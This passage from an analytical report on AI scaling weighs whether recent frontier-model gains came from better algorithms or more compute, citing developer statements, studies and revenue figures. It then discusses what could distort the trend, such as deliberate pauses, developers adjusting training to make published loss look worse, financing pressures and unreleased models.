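Much of the recent progress came without larger training runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

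In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credits algorithms with much of the recent improvement. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a developer would still need a great deal of computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Other evidence suggests that computation played a larger role. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of an earlier period, found that added computation had contributed more than better algorithms. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examined thousands of publicly released models and found that the best performance at a given computing budget stayed about the same over time for most tasks, with mathematical reasoning the exception. Closed models may differ, which would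 fit McCandlish's account.

The two causes are also hard to separate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. A developer who never trained a large model would get little benefit from them, or might not notice that they worked.

Both the algorithms and the computation required money. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. That income helps explain why the costs that worried Thompson's group and Lohn and Musser did not stop neural networks from growing.

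The measured progress is strong evidence against forecasts that ability would soon stop rising, whatever caused that progress. It is much weaker evidence about limits from memory bandwidth or latency, because a model that improved through better algorithms doesn't show that a much larger training run would work, and no known run has come close to the scale where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect trouble. Dettmers predicted in 2025 that scaling had one or two years left, and that period lasts until the end of 2027. Benchmark scores also can't show whether a mathematical argument like the Ingenia theorem is valid.

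### What could distort the trend

Companies may slow down on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Longer pauses, however, could produce a plateau without any technical limit.

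A plateau in published loss could also be misleading. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses partly to support common limits, which developers would agree not to cross until they could monitor their models better. Kaplan warns that such limits would give developers a reason to make their loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. This would do their business little harm, since customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. Developers might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, and their models would then keep improving while the loss stayed flat.

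Financing problems could also cause a slowdown. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St., and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. If companies cut spending, training runs could stop growing even though larger runs would still have lowered the models' loss.

The best public models are behind what developers have achieved, because developers keep some models secret. Anthropic's unreleased model from August 2026 already had a loss of 0.238, almost as low as Claude Fable 5.2's. Anthropic's November model scored about seven points higher than Fable 5.2 on the company's capability index.
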